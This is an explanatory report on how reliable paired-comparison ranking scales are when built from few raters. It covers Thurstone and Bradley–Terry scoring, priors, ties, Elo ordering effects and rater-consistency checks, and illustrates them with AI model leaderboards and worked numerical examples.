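# How reliable are ranking scales built from paired comparisons by a few raters?

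## What a paired-comparison scale is and how it can be unreliable

A paired-comparison scale is a set of scores computed from many choices between two things. People see two essays, two images or two chatbot answers at a time and say which is better, and a statistical model turns their choices into one number for each essay, image or chatbot. The method comes from 1920s psychology. Exam researchers later adopted it, and AI developers now use it to rank language, image and video models.

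Suppose that five people compare six language models, A to F. The organiser writes 20 prompts, collects every model's answer to each prompt, and shows each person every pair of answers to the same prompt. Six models make 15 pairs, so each person makes 300 choices and the five together make 1,500. Each model takes part in 500 of them. A table of scores comes out (the figures are invented, but they fit together as the standard model requires):

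| Model | Comparisons won, out of 500 | Score (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 368 | 0.9 |
| B | 317 | 0.5 |
| C | 263 | 0.1 |
| D | 236 | −0.1 |
| E | 195 | −0.4 |
| F | 121 | −1.0 |

An *item* is anything placed on the scale. Here the items are models, represented by their answers; in an exam study they are scripts. A *rater* (also called a judge, assessor, annotator or observer) is a person who chooses between items, and all the raters in one study form its *panel*. A *comparison* is one rater's choice between two items, also called a vote when the items are models. An item's *score* is its estimated position on the scale, and the gap between two scores corresponds to how often one item should beat the other. The gap of 0.2 logits between C and D means that C wins about 55 comparisons in 100, and the gap of 1.9 between A and F means that A wins about 87. Only the gaps are meaningful, so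 six terrible models could produce the same table as six excellent ones.

### From one observer to a panel

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions does not always pick the same one. Thurstone supposed that the excellence an observer perceives in a sample fluctuates around a most common value, and he used the inconsistency to measure how far apart two samples are. They are far apart if the observer prefers the first on 95 occasions in 100, and close together if the observer prefers it on 55. The calculation uses no physical measure of excellence. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later described the scale's unit as "frankly subjective", but insisted that the method still allows formal checks of internal consistency.

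Thurstone's law described the judgments of a single observer. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), he wrote that this person would ideally judge every pair several hundred times, which is hard to imagine with essays. He instead used a group in which each member judged each pair once, on the condition that the group not be "split in some curious way with prejudices" for or against particular features of the items. A panel of five would have trouble meeting this condition, because one member with a strong preference for long answers supplies a fifth of the data.

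Most studies now use the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the odds that one item beats another to the difference between their scores. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In practice, the model gives results very similar to those of the simplest version of Thurstone's model.

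Bradley became interested in paired comparisons through taste tests, where people tire quickly and judge more easily with few samples in front of them. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) reprints an example from the 1952 paper in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, each judging every pair of diets five times. For the first taster, diet 1 won one of its ten comparisons, and diets 2 and 3 won seven each. For the second, diets 1, 2 and 3 won seven, five and three. Together, the totals are 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20, and a test on the pooled choices finds no clear difference between the diets. But the tasters' preferences differed sharply. By Bradley's figures, chance alone would produce so large a disagreement about once in 70 tries. The pooled scale ranks diet 1 last, as the first taster did, although the second taster liked it best.

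Educational researchers adopted the method, which they call comparative judgement, for exam scripts, essays and design portfolios. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes its use for language models, image generators and image compression, where automatic measures often don't match people's preferences. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that on model leaderboards, the items are language models, and each vote records a preference between two models' responses to the same prompt.

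### Why people compare instead of rating

Raters could instead give marks out of ten, but people interpret the numbers differently, which is the reason Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) give in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* for preferring comparisons. Suppose one rater would give two answers 6 and 8, and a stricter rater would give them 3 and 5. Both prefer the second answer. But if the lenient rater marks only the first answer and the strict rater marks only the second, the first scores higher, by 6 to 5. If each rater had compared the two answers, both would have chosen the second.

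A rater's use of the scale can also drift during a long session. Thurstone noted in 1927 that someone who looks at two handwriting samples in an unusually generous mood will probably see more excellence in both, so the effect largely cancels out when the rater chooses between them. Comparison does not protect against lapses of attention or a liking for one style of answer, because these affect one item more than the other.

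Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, accept that comparing cancels raters' severity and leniency, but they question two larger claims that advocates of comparative judgement have made.

One psychological argument for paired comparison is that people are better at comparing things than at judging them singly. Advocates usually cite Thurstone or the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote in 2004 that all judgments are comparisons of one thing with another. Kelly and colleagues point out that Laming went on to call these judgments "little better than ordinal". He thought people were better at comparing, but not that they were good at it, and he used his research to argue for exam questions that markers can score objectively.

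Thurstone's work also gives less direct support for comparing longer items, because his observers judged things they could take in almost at a glance. A rater comparing two essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on a private standard of what a good essay looks like, which comparison was supposed to prevent. The same problem arises with two long chatbot answers or two videos shown one after the other. I would still use comparisons, since a rater's constant severity applies equally to both items and doesn't affect the choice between them.

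The other claim is that experts' pooled choices are inherently valid. In 2009 the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt asked what better evidence of validity there could be than many judges agreeing that the same piece of work is better. Kelly and colleagues answer that advocates seldom say who counts as an expert. Pollitt himself would let any interested party take part, and might then exclude the choices of "misfits", raters who differ too much from the rest, which would make agreement with the panel the test of expertise.

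In one study, students and teachers separately compared pieces of work about a chemistry experiment. Both groups' scales were highly reliable, at 0.893 for the students and 0.874 for the teachers on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. But the students favoured factual recall while the teachers favoured scientific explanation, a difference that the reliability coefficients don't show.

Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, replied that they had never held the view attributed to them and agreed that it would be a weak basis for reforming exams. They pointed to years of their own validation studies, in which scores from comparisons correlated with established tests of the same understanding, though usually only modestly, and the tests themselves often performed poorly. In some studies, postgraduates who had last studied mathematics at 16 produced unreliable scores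 that matched those of mathematicians only modestly, so it matters who judges. On the main point, the two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, since both want evidence of validity beyond the fact that experts made the choices.

### Four different questions

Reports on such scales often use one word, "reliable", for four different things. The examples below come from the invented study of six models.

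| Question | Term | How the answer could be no |
|---|---|---|
| Do different raters make the same choice on the same pair? | Agreement | Two raters read the same answers from A and B and pick different winners. |
| Would a repeat of the study give nearly the same scores? | Reliability | A scores 0.9 with this panel and 0.3 with the next. |
| Would a repeat give the same order? | Rank stability | C and D change places. |
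| Does the scale measure what its makers claim? | Validity | The makers announce the most accurate model, but the raters chose the most fluent answers. |

Scores can be reliable even when raters often disagree. Suppose model A beats model B in about 60 of 100 comparisons because each rater independently picks A with probability 0.6 on every prompt. Two raters then make the same choice only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), barely above the 50% expected by chance. But if the 100 comparisons were repeated many times, A would finish ahead about 97% of the time, because the random variation in individual choices averages out. High agreement can also be misleading. Five colleagues who all like bullet points will agree with one another, but a panel from elsewhere may reverse their result.

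Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not error, and it describes the table as a whole. If all 1,500 comparisons in the invented study were independent, that share would be about 98%, but C and D would still change places in roughly one repeat of the study out of 20, because only 27 wins separate them. The wide gap between A and F raises the overall reliability but doesn't help show which of two neighbours is better.

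The comparisons are not independent, because the same five people made all of them on the same 20 prompts. Those five people may closely reproduce the table in a repeat even if five new people would not. Finding out what users in general prefer requires a repeat with new people.

A scale can produce the same ranking every time the comparisons are repeated and still not measure what it is meant to measure. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video2World*, tested AI coding agents that rebuild a filmed scene as a simulation in which a robot must carry out the filmed task. GPT-6 Astra reproduced the shapes of objects more accurately than Claude Fable 5.1, with an average error of 0.69 cm against 1.00 cm. But the robot completed the task in 10.7% of cases in GPT-6 Astra's simulations, against 25.5% in Claude Fable 5.1's. Raters who chose the simulation with the more accurate objects could agree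 perfectly, yet their choices would be little guide to which simulation lets the robot complete the task.

### What counts as a small panel

In this report, a small panel has about ten raters or fewer. Most panels in the field are larger, but panels this small are not rare. Across 101 judgement sessions from published and unpublished research, Kinnear and colleagues found a median of 22 raters, and 21 sessions had ten or fewer. About three quarters of those 21 sessions used experts, who are scarce. The rest collected choices from laypeople or novices to compare with experts' choices. Thurstone's own studies usually had more than 200 raters, according to a review that Kelly and colleagues cite.

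Recent studies of generative models are near or below the line. Tang and colleagues collected 243 judgments from 12 raters. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about images, used 360 comparisons from 12 volunteers to find which of several benchmarks had the most visually diverse pictures. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, is most similar to the invented case, as it used six models and seven raters.

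A scale can depend mostly on the votes of only some of its raters. In *WorldJen*, seven raters cast 2,696 votes. One of them, a co-author, cast 750, and three external raters cast 1,647 between them, so these four people supplied 89% of the data. The other three raters cast the remaining 299 votes.

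## Turning choices into scores

*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) gives an example with three items and 30 judgments of each pair. The raters choose item 2 over item 1 by 27 to 3, item 3 over item 1 by 30 to 0, and item 3 over item 2 by 23 to 7.

| | Wins over item 1 | Wins over item 2 | Wins over item 3 | Total wins, out of 60 |
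|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | – | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Item 2 | 27 | – | 7 | 34 |
| Item 3 | 30 | 23 | – | 53 |

The table doesn't show who made which choice, so the methods below count every choice equally. Models that weight raters by quality come later, along with standard errors.

### Counting wins

The simplest scale is the win total, shown in the table's last column. If every item meets every other item equally often, win totals put the items in the same order as the Bradley–Terry model does. Hamilton and colleagues explain that one way to derive the model is to require that the win totals contain all the information in the table about the items' strengths.

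Win totals are a poor guide to the distances between items because no item can win more than 60 times, however good it is. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk cite an experiment in which scores from a fitted model followed direct ratings of image quality more closely than win totals did.

Win totals can also give the wrong order when items face different opponents. Suppose two more models join the six invented ones from the previous section, where A scored 0.9 and F scored −1.0. Model X meets only F and wins 70 of 100 comparisons. Model Y meets only A and wins 45 of 100. X has more wins, but the Bradley–Terry model puts Y about 0.85 logits higher because Y faced the strongest of the six models and X faced the weakest.

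### Thurstone's Case V

Thurstone's general law allows each item to fluctuate by a different amount and the fluctuations of two items to be correlated, which leaves too many unknowns to estimate. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian paired comparison with the bpcs package*, describe Case V as Thurstone's best-known simplification. It assumes that all items fluctuate equally and independently.

Item i then has a true quality qᵢ, and the quality that a rater perceives on one occasion follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean qᵢ and standard deviation σ. The rater chooses whichever item seems better at that moment. The difference between two perceived qualities is also normal, with standard deviation σ√2, so

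P(i beats j) = Φ( (qᵢ − qⱼ) / (σ√2) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Running the formula backwards turns a share of wins into a distance:

qᵢ − qⱼ = σ√2 × Φ⁻¹(share of comparisons that i won)

Nobody can observe σ, so the researcher picks a value that gives a convenient unit. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk set σ√2 to 1.4826, so that when two items differ by one unit, 75% of choices favour the better one. A difference of two units corresponds to 91%. They call the unit a just-objectionable difference. The older name, just-noticeable difference, would be misleading because a blurred picture and a noisy one can look very different and still be equally bad.

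For items 1 and 2, the share of wins is 27 out of 30, or 0.9. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and 1.28 × 1.4826 gives 1.90 units. The paper gives 2.72, the correct value for 29 wins out of 30. Anyone checking software against this example should expect 1.90. The paper's figure for items 2 and 3, 1.08 units, is correct.

The assumption of equal fluctuation is questionable when the items are generative models, since some models vary more in quality from answer to answer than others. Suppose model G's answers are on average better than model H's by one standard deviation of H's answers. If both models vary equally, raters choose G 76% of the time. If G's answers vary three times as much as H's, the share falls to 62%, and the Case V estimate is less than half of the real gap in average quality. The Bradley–Terry model has the same weakness because it also relies on how often one item wins, and an erratic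 model can be better on average without winning much more often.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength πᵢ, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

An item with strength 3 beats an item with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. The score is the natural logarithm of the strength, sᵢ = ln πᵢ, and the formula in terms of scores is

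P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Only the gaps between scores matter, so the researcher has to fix a zero point, usually by setting one item's score to 0 or making all the scores sum to 0.

Under this model, odds multiply along a chain of items. In the example, item 2 beats item 1 by 9 to 1, and item 3 beats item 2 by 23 to 7, or about 3.3 to 1. Item 3 should therefore beat item 1 by about 30 to 1, losing about once in 30 comparisons. It actually won all 30, which fits the model well, since an item with those odds would do so about 37% of the time. Hamilton and colleagues trace this rule to the statistician I. J. Good, who showed in 1955 that the model follows from it.

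The rule also limits which sets of win rates the Bradley–Terry model can fit. Six models form 15 pairs, each with its own win rate, and Bradley–Terry has to reproduce all 15 rates from five gaps between scores. Fang and colleagues point out that it cannot represent a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. If three items beat each other in a circle by equal margins, their fitted scores are identical, so the scores don't show that every pair had a clear winner.

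### Finding the scores that fit best

The results for each pair in the example give an estimate of the distance between its two items. The estimate is ln 9 = 2.20 logits for items 1 and 2, 1.19 logits for items 2 and 3, and infinity for the pair with the 30 to 0 result. A single set of scores has to fit all of these distances. One older method chooses the scores whose gaps come closest to the pairwise distances, but it can't fit an infinite distance.

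The standard method is maximum likelihood. For any proposed set of scores, one can work out how probable the observed choices would have been. This probability is the likelihood, and it is the product, over all the choices, of the model's probability for the item that won. Researchers usually work with its logarithm:

ln L = Σ wᵢⱼ × ln( πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) )

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j and the sum covers every ordered pair of items. If all three items had equal scores, every choice would have probability ½, and ln L would be 90 × ln ½ = −62.4. The best scores raise it to −26.9. Those scores are 0, 2.47 and 3.79 logits.

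We can check the fitted scores by comparing each item's predicted number of wins with its actual number, because the two are equal at the maximum. The scores give item 1 a 7.8% chance against item 2 and a 2.2% chance against item 3. Over 30 comparisons of each pair, that predicts 2.34 + 0.66 = 3 wins, which matches item 1's actual total.

No formula gives the best scores directly, so a program has to approach them step by step. Zermelo's update replaces each strength with

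new πᵢ = (total wins of i) / Σⱼ [ nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) ]

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. In the example, start with all three strengths at 1. Item 1 has 3 wins, and the sum is 30/2 + 30/2 = 30, so its new strength is 0.1. Items 2 and 3 get 34/30 = 1.13 and 53/30 = 1.77. Taking logarithms and setting item 1 to zero gives scores of 0, 2.43 and 2.87. A second round gives 0, 2.58 and 3.30, and after about 20 rounds the scores settle at 0, 2.47 and 3.79.

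As *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) explains, the update reaches the maximum from any positive starting values, provided that a maximum exists, but it can be slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equation into a faster update:

new πᵢ = Σⱼ [ wᵢⱼ πⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) ] / Σⱼ [ wⱼᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) ]

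On the three items, the faster method reaches 2.47 and 3.79 in three rounds. In Newman's tests on simulated data with 1,000 items and 50,000 comparisons, it needed 12 rounds on average, compared with 1,270 for Zermelo's. Fang and colleagues warn that updating all the items at once can prevent the faster method from converging, so the program should update them one at a time.

With six models or 30 essays, ordinary statistical software can run any of these methods almost instantly. *SciArena* (2025), a leaderboard for answers to questions about the scientific literature, fits the scoring model as a logistic regression whose coefficients are the scores. Each vote becomes a row of data with +1 in the column for the model shown first, −1 in the column for the other model and 0 everywhere else, and the outcome records whether the first model won.

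### Why the two models nearly agree

Case V can use maximum likelihood too, with Φ in place of the Bradley–Terry formula. On the three items it gives 0, 2.07 and 3.25 units. These look different from 0, 2.47 and 3.79 only because the units differ. On either scale item 2 lies about two thirds of the way from item 1 to item 3, and the fitted win rates hardly differ:

| Pair | Observed | Bradley–Terry | Case V |
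|---|---|---|---|
| Item 2 over item 1 | 90.0% | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| Item 3 over item 1 | 100.0% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Item 3 over item 2 | 76.7% | 78.9% | 78.7% |

In Thurstone's model the difference between two perceived qualities follows a normal curve, and in the Bradley–Terry model it follows a logistic curve. In both models, an item's win rate rises from near 0%, passes through 50% when the two items are equal, and levels off near 100%. Once the scales are matched using a factor of about 1.7, the two models' win rates never differ by more than one percentage point.

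The Bradley–Terry model and the rescaled Case V differ, in relative terms, when two items are far apart. At a gap of 5 logits, the weaker item wins about once in 150 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 600 under Case V. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) prefers Bradley–Terry's logistic curve partly because it allows for more upsets and partly because it is easier to compute. A panel would need hundreds of comparisons of one very lopsided pair to tell which curve was right. With a few raters, the choice makes little difference, and Bradley–Terry is more convenient because more software supports it.

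### When no finite scores exist

The 30 to 0 result in the example did not put item 1 infinitely far below item 3, because item 1 beat item 2 three times and item 2 beat item 3 seven times. If the three raters who preferred item 1 to item 2 had chosen item 2 instead, item 1 would have lost all 60 of its comparisons. Lowering its score would then always improve the fit, so the best estimate would be minus infinity.

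Fang and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores, which L. R. Ford proved in 1957. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. One can check this by drawing an arrow from each item to every item it has beaten. The condition holds if one can get from any item to any other by following the arrows.

The condition fails if any item is unbeaten or never wins. It can also fail when every item has both won and lost. Suppose that A and B each win some comparisons against the other, that C and D do the same, and that A and B win every comparison against C and D. The gap within each pair is finite, but the gap between the two pairs has no upper limit.

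Software can hide the problem. The correct score for an unbeaten item is infinite, and Newman notes that Zermelo's update takes infinitely many rounds to reach it. A program that stops after a fixed number of rounds prints an ordinary-looking score that depends on when it stopped. Researchers sometimes remove the items that cause the problem, as Newman did with three of 66 monkeys in a study of dominance. Removal makes little sense on a leaderboard, because the unbeaten item may be the best model.

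### Small panels and unanimous answers

Wide gaps between items are hard to measure even before the answers become unanimous. Going from 15 to 16 wins out of 30 raises the estimated gap by 0.13 logits, going from 27 to 28 raises it by 0.44, and going from 29 to 30 makes it infinite. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found in simulations that scaling becomes especially unreliable when items are more than two of their units apart, the distance at which the higher item is preferred about 91% of the time.

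Small panels are often unanimous. If each rater independently has a 75% chance of choosing the better item, five raters all choose it 24% of the time (0.75⁵), while thirty raters all choose it in about one of every 5,600 comparisons.

| Raters | Preference 60% | Preference 75% | Preference 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 24% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 6% | 35% |
| 30 | almost never | 0.02% | 4% |

Raters who share tastes will be unanimous more often than this. The problem mostly affects studies that place individual essays, images or videos on the scale and have each rater judge each pair once. In the invented study of six models, each pair had 100 comparisons. If those were independent, even A would have only about a one in a million chance of beating F in all 100.

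Unanimous answers bias the scale as well as breaking the computation. If five raters compare a pair in which the true preference for the better item is 75%, or 1.10 logits, about a quarter of such panels will be unanimous and produce an infinite estimate. If those panels are discarded, the rest give an average gap of only 0.79 logits, because nearly all the discarded panels unanimously favoured the better item.

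Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated 1,000 studies of six items whose true scores were 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. With ordinary maximum likelihood, the estimated scores were too far apart on average. When they dropped the pairs on which all raters agreed, the estimates were too close together.

Their remedy is a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. Infinite differences between real images are implausible, so they multiply the likelihood by a factor that favours moderate distances. They derive this factor from the study itself. First, they change each unanimous result to the nearest non-unanimous one (30 to 0 becomes 29 to 1). For each pair, they then calculate a curve showing how probable each distance is given the votes, and they average the curves over all pairs. In the three-item example, the average peaks at about 2.5 units. They also add a small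 constant to the factor so that larger distances remain possible if the votes strongly support them.

The prior reduced the bias in the six-item simulation. Another set of 10,000 simulated studies used five items one unit apart. Errors could be very large with fewer than 20 observers, and the prior helped most in the smallest panels. The simulated observers all behaved exactly as Case V requires and answered independently, so the benefit is less certain for a real panel of five, whose members may share a bias.

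An earlier prior, which treated the scores as draws from a normal distribution, did worse in the same tests. It made the confidence intervals much narrower but increased the error in the scores, so a narrow interval may mean only that the prior was strong.

Newman describes a simpler prior that needs no special software. It gives every item two imaginary comparisons against an average item, one won and one lost, so no item is unbeaten or winless and finite scores always exist. For two items and five raters, a 5 to 0 result now gives a gap of 2.20 logits. If the true gap is 1.10, the average estimate over many such panels is 0.99, compared with 0.79 when unanimous panels are discarded. However, the prior underestimates large gaps. If raters prefer one item 99% of the time, the true gap is 4.60 logits, but most panels of five will be unanimous and give an estimate of 2.20.

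Different priors can give very different scores from the same votes. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), a study of language-model evaluation, subtracts a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. Under this penalty, the 5 to 0 result gives a gap of about 4.7 logits, more than twice the gap under Newman's prior. In the three-item example, which has 90 judgments, Newman's prior changes the scores only from 0, 2.47 and 3.79 to about 0, 2.24 and 3.48. Anyone publishing a scale from a small panel should state the prior, because the top and bottom scores may depend on it more than on the raters.

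### Ties

Some studies let raters answer that neither item is better, and such a tie usually counts as half a win for each item. *GenArena* (2026), a benchmark for image generation and editing, and *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) both do this. *SciArena* gets the same effect by entering every vote twice and counting one copy of each tie as a win for each item. Doubling the votes doesn't change the scores, but it makes the data look twice as large, so regression software will report standard errors that are too small.

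Counting a tie as half a win for each item can shrink the scale. Suppose raters compare two items 100 times, choosing the first 45 times, the second 15 times and neither 40 times. Half-wins turn this into 65 to 35, a gap of 0.62 logits. Without the ties, the first item wins 45 to 15, a gap of 1.10 logits. The correct gap depends on how raters would have chosen in the 40 ties if they had been forced to. It is 0.62 if they would have chosen at random, and 1.10 if they had slight preferences that would have split 3 to 1 like the other choices.

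Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated observers who answered "no preference" whenever they perceived a difference smaller than about 0.7 units. Counting the ties as half-votes made the confidence intervals narrower but underestimated the distances, and the total error was larger than with forced choices. They recommend asking raters to choose every time.

A study that already contains ties can use a model by Roger Davidson, from 1970, which gives ties their own probability:

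P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(tie) = 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

The program estimates an extra number, ν, along with the strengths. ν is the odds of a tie between two equal items, so if ν is 0.5, equal items tie one time in three. Ties become rarer as items move apart, so frequent ties are evidence that two items are close. For the 45, 15 and 40 in the example, Davidson's model gives 1.10 logits, because with only two items the ties affect only the estimate of ν. Mattos and Ramos provide free software that fits this model with normal priors on the scores, which also keep the scores of unbeaten items finite. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk caution that a tie model needs more data, ideally including judgments of identical pairs, which a small panel may not have time to make.

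### Elo ratings and the order of the votes

Many AI leaderboards call their scores Elo ratings, after the system that Arpad Elo designed for chess. An Elo rating changes after every game. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), which ranks language models separately for each user, writes out the rule:

expected result of a = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

new R_a = R_a + K × (actual result − expected result)

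R_a and R_b are the current ratings. The actual result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and K sets the size of the steps (32 in that study). The less expected a win is, the more it raises the winner's rating, so beating a much weaker opponent adds little.

Elo's expected result is the Bradley–Terry win probability in different units. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) therefore proposes a joint name for the two methods. They differ in how they calculate the scores. Maximum likelihood finds the scores that best fit all the votes together. Elo processes the votes once, in order, adjusting the two ratings slightly to better fit each vote without revisiting earlier ones. The latest votes therefore have the most influence.

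Suppose models X and Y both start with an Elo score of 1500 and meet ten times, winning five each. With K at 32, X finishes about 50 points behind if it wins the first five votes and about 50 points ahead if Y does. X's expected win rate is therefore 43% or 57%, depending only on the order of the votes. Bradley–Terry gives X and Y equal scores in either order.

Clark, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *Why rate when you could compare?*, measured how the order of real choices affects Elo ratings. They had 56 students each make 82 choices about which of two men looked stronger, using a set of 82 photographs. They then computed Elo ratings from the same choices in 100 different orders. The correlations between the resulting sets of ratings ranged from 0.86 to 0.95. Averaging the ratings over all 100 orders removed this variation, and the averages correlated with Bradley–Terry scores at more than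 0.999.

Elo's sensitivity to order is useful in chess, where players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more. But an essay or a fixed set of model outputs doesn't change during a study. *GenAI Arena* (2024), a voting site for image and video generators, gave this sensitivity as its reason for following Chatbot Arena and fitting the Bradley–Terry model instead. *SciArena* also chose Bradley–Terry. Many leaderboards now use "Elo" only to describe the units, so readers have to check the methods to find out whether the order of the votes affected the scores.

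### Converting between units

Leaderboards usually convert logits to rating points with the formula that *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* states:

rating = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × score

One logit is about 174 Elo points, because 400 / ln 10 is 173.7. If 0 logits is set at 1500 points, model A's 0.9 logits in the invented study become 1656 points and model F's −1.0 becomes 1326. The choice of 1500 is arbitrary, so ratings from different leaderboards can't be compared directly. The table converts gaps between two items, using Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's definition of Thurstone units.

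| Better item wins | Logits | Rating points | Thurstone units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 191 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 798 | 3.45 |

A gap in rating points corresponds to a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)). A gap that looks large can reflect a small preference. For example, a lead of 10 points means about 51.4 wins in 100.

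Some programs print strengths instead of scores. The three items' strengths are 1, 11.8 and 44.2, which make item 3 look far more exceptional than their scores of 0, 2.47 and 3.79 do. Clark and colleagues had to take logarithms of their program's output before comparing it with the Elo ratings. You can tell which kind of number a program prints by checking whether the ratio of two items' values or the difference between them reproduces the win rate.

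## Checking whether raters are consistent and agree

The scoring methods in the previous section give careless and careful choices the same weight. The organiser can check each rater's consistency by looking for choices that contradict each other and by showing some pairs twice, and can then check how often different raters agree.

### Choices that go in a circle

A rater who prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A has made three choices that no ranking can fit. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, used the number of these *circular triads* to measure consistency. Checking groups of three is enough to detect any contradiction, because every longer circle of preferences contains a circular triad (*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, 2026).

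If a rater has judged every pair of n items once, the win totals give the number of circular triads:

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

where sᵢ is the number of wins of item i. The first term counts all the groups of three. An item with s wins beats both of the others in s(s − 1)/2 of these groups, so the second term counts the groups with an outright winner. The groups without one are circular.

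Take six items with 5, 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins. They form 20 groups of three, and 10 + 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 19 of these have an outright winner. That leaves one circular triad, among the three items with two wins each. The *coefficient of consistence* compares this number with the largest possible one:

coefficient = 1 − (circular triads / maximum)

The maximum is (n³ − n)/24 for an odd number of items and (n³ − 4n)/24 for an even number. For six items it is 8, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

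A rater who chooses at random among six items averages five circular triads, because random choices among three items are circular a quarter of the time. This gives an average consistency coefficient of 0.375 rather than zero. About 5% of random raters would have one circular triad or none, so even a coefficient of 0.875, which means one circular triad, is only moderate evidence that the rater was paying attention. With four items the check is almost useless, because 37.5% of random raters would have no circular triads.

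More prompts make the check much stronger. In the invented study of six models, each rater compared six answers on each of 20 prompts, which gives one count per prompt. A rater choosing at random would average 100 circular triads in total and would rarely have fewer than 80. The organiser has to count the triads within each prompt. If a rater prefers model A's answer to B's on one prompt, B's to C's on another and C's to A's on a third, the rater has not been inconsistent, because the answers differ from prompt to prompt.

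Counting circular triads within each prompt also helps explain why two models have similar scores. A rater who chose at random, using the win rates in the invented table as probabilities, would produce about 74 circular triads over the 20 prompts. A rater who ranked the six answers consistently on every prompt would produce none, and could still have the same overall win rates if different models did well on different prompts.

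The coefficient needs no extra comparisons and no known right answers, an advantage that *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) points out. However, each rater must judge every pair, which is realistic for six items (15 pairs) but rarely for 30 essays (435 pairs). With four items, allowing ties raises the maximum number of inconsistent triads from 2 to 4, according to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017).

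The number of circular triads also depends heavily on where a rater makes a mistake. Someone who ranks six items perfectly but clicks the wrong button when comparing the best with the worst creates four circular triads, and the coefficient falls to 0.5. The same mistake between two neighbours creates none, because it only swaps their places in the ranking. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, remarked that Kendall and Babington Smith had counted triads only because it was simple and convenient. One alternative is to count the fewest choices that would have to change for some ranking to fit them all. That count is one when the only mistake is between the best and worst items.

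Circular choices can also be sincere. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk explain that they usually arise because the items differ in several respects and the respect that decides the choice changes from one comparison to the next. A rater might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity, and C over A because A is far too long. A rater who always picks the longer answer gets a perfect coefficient of 1, so the coefficient can't be used to tell whether a rater followed the instructions.

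### Showing the same pair twice

A more direct check is to show a rater some pairs twice during the study and count how often the choice stays the same. The second showing should come late enough that the rater doesn't remember the first, and it should swap the two sides. With the sides swapped, a rater who always clicks on the left will reverse every repeated choice instead of looking perfectly consistent.

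A few repeated pairs give only a rough estimate of a rater's consistency. If a rater makes the same choice on 24 of 30 repeated pairs, the rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. Thirty repeats would add 10% to each rater's work in the invented study.

*How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable* (Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people repeat their own judgments more closely when they compare images than when they rate them. Five radiologists and one resident judged two sets of 50 abdominal CT scans, at least two weeks apart. Both sets contained the same 25 original scans. For each set, the raters repeatedly chose the better of two scans until software could rank all 50, and they also rated every scan from 1 to 5.

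For each rater, the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation between the two ranks, or the two ratings, of those 25 scans. A value of 1 means the two match perfectly, and a value near 0 means the first does not help predict the second.

| Rater | Comparisons (95% interval) | Ratings (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 (0.33 to 0.83) | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.45) |
| 2 | 0.32 (0.00 to 0.64) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.23) |
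| 3 | 0.60 (0.26 to 0.80) | 0.61 (0.29 to 0.81) |
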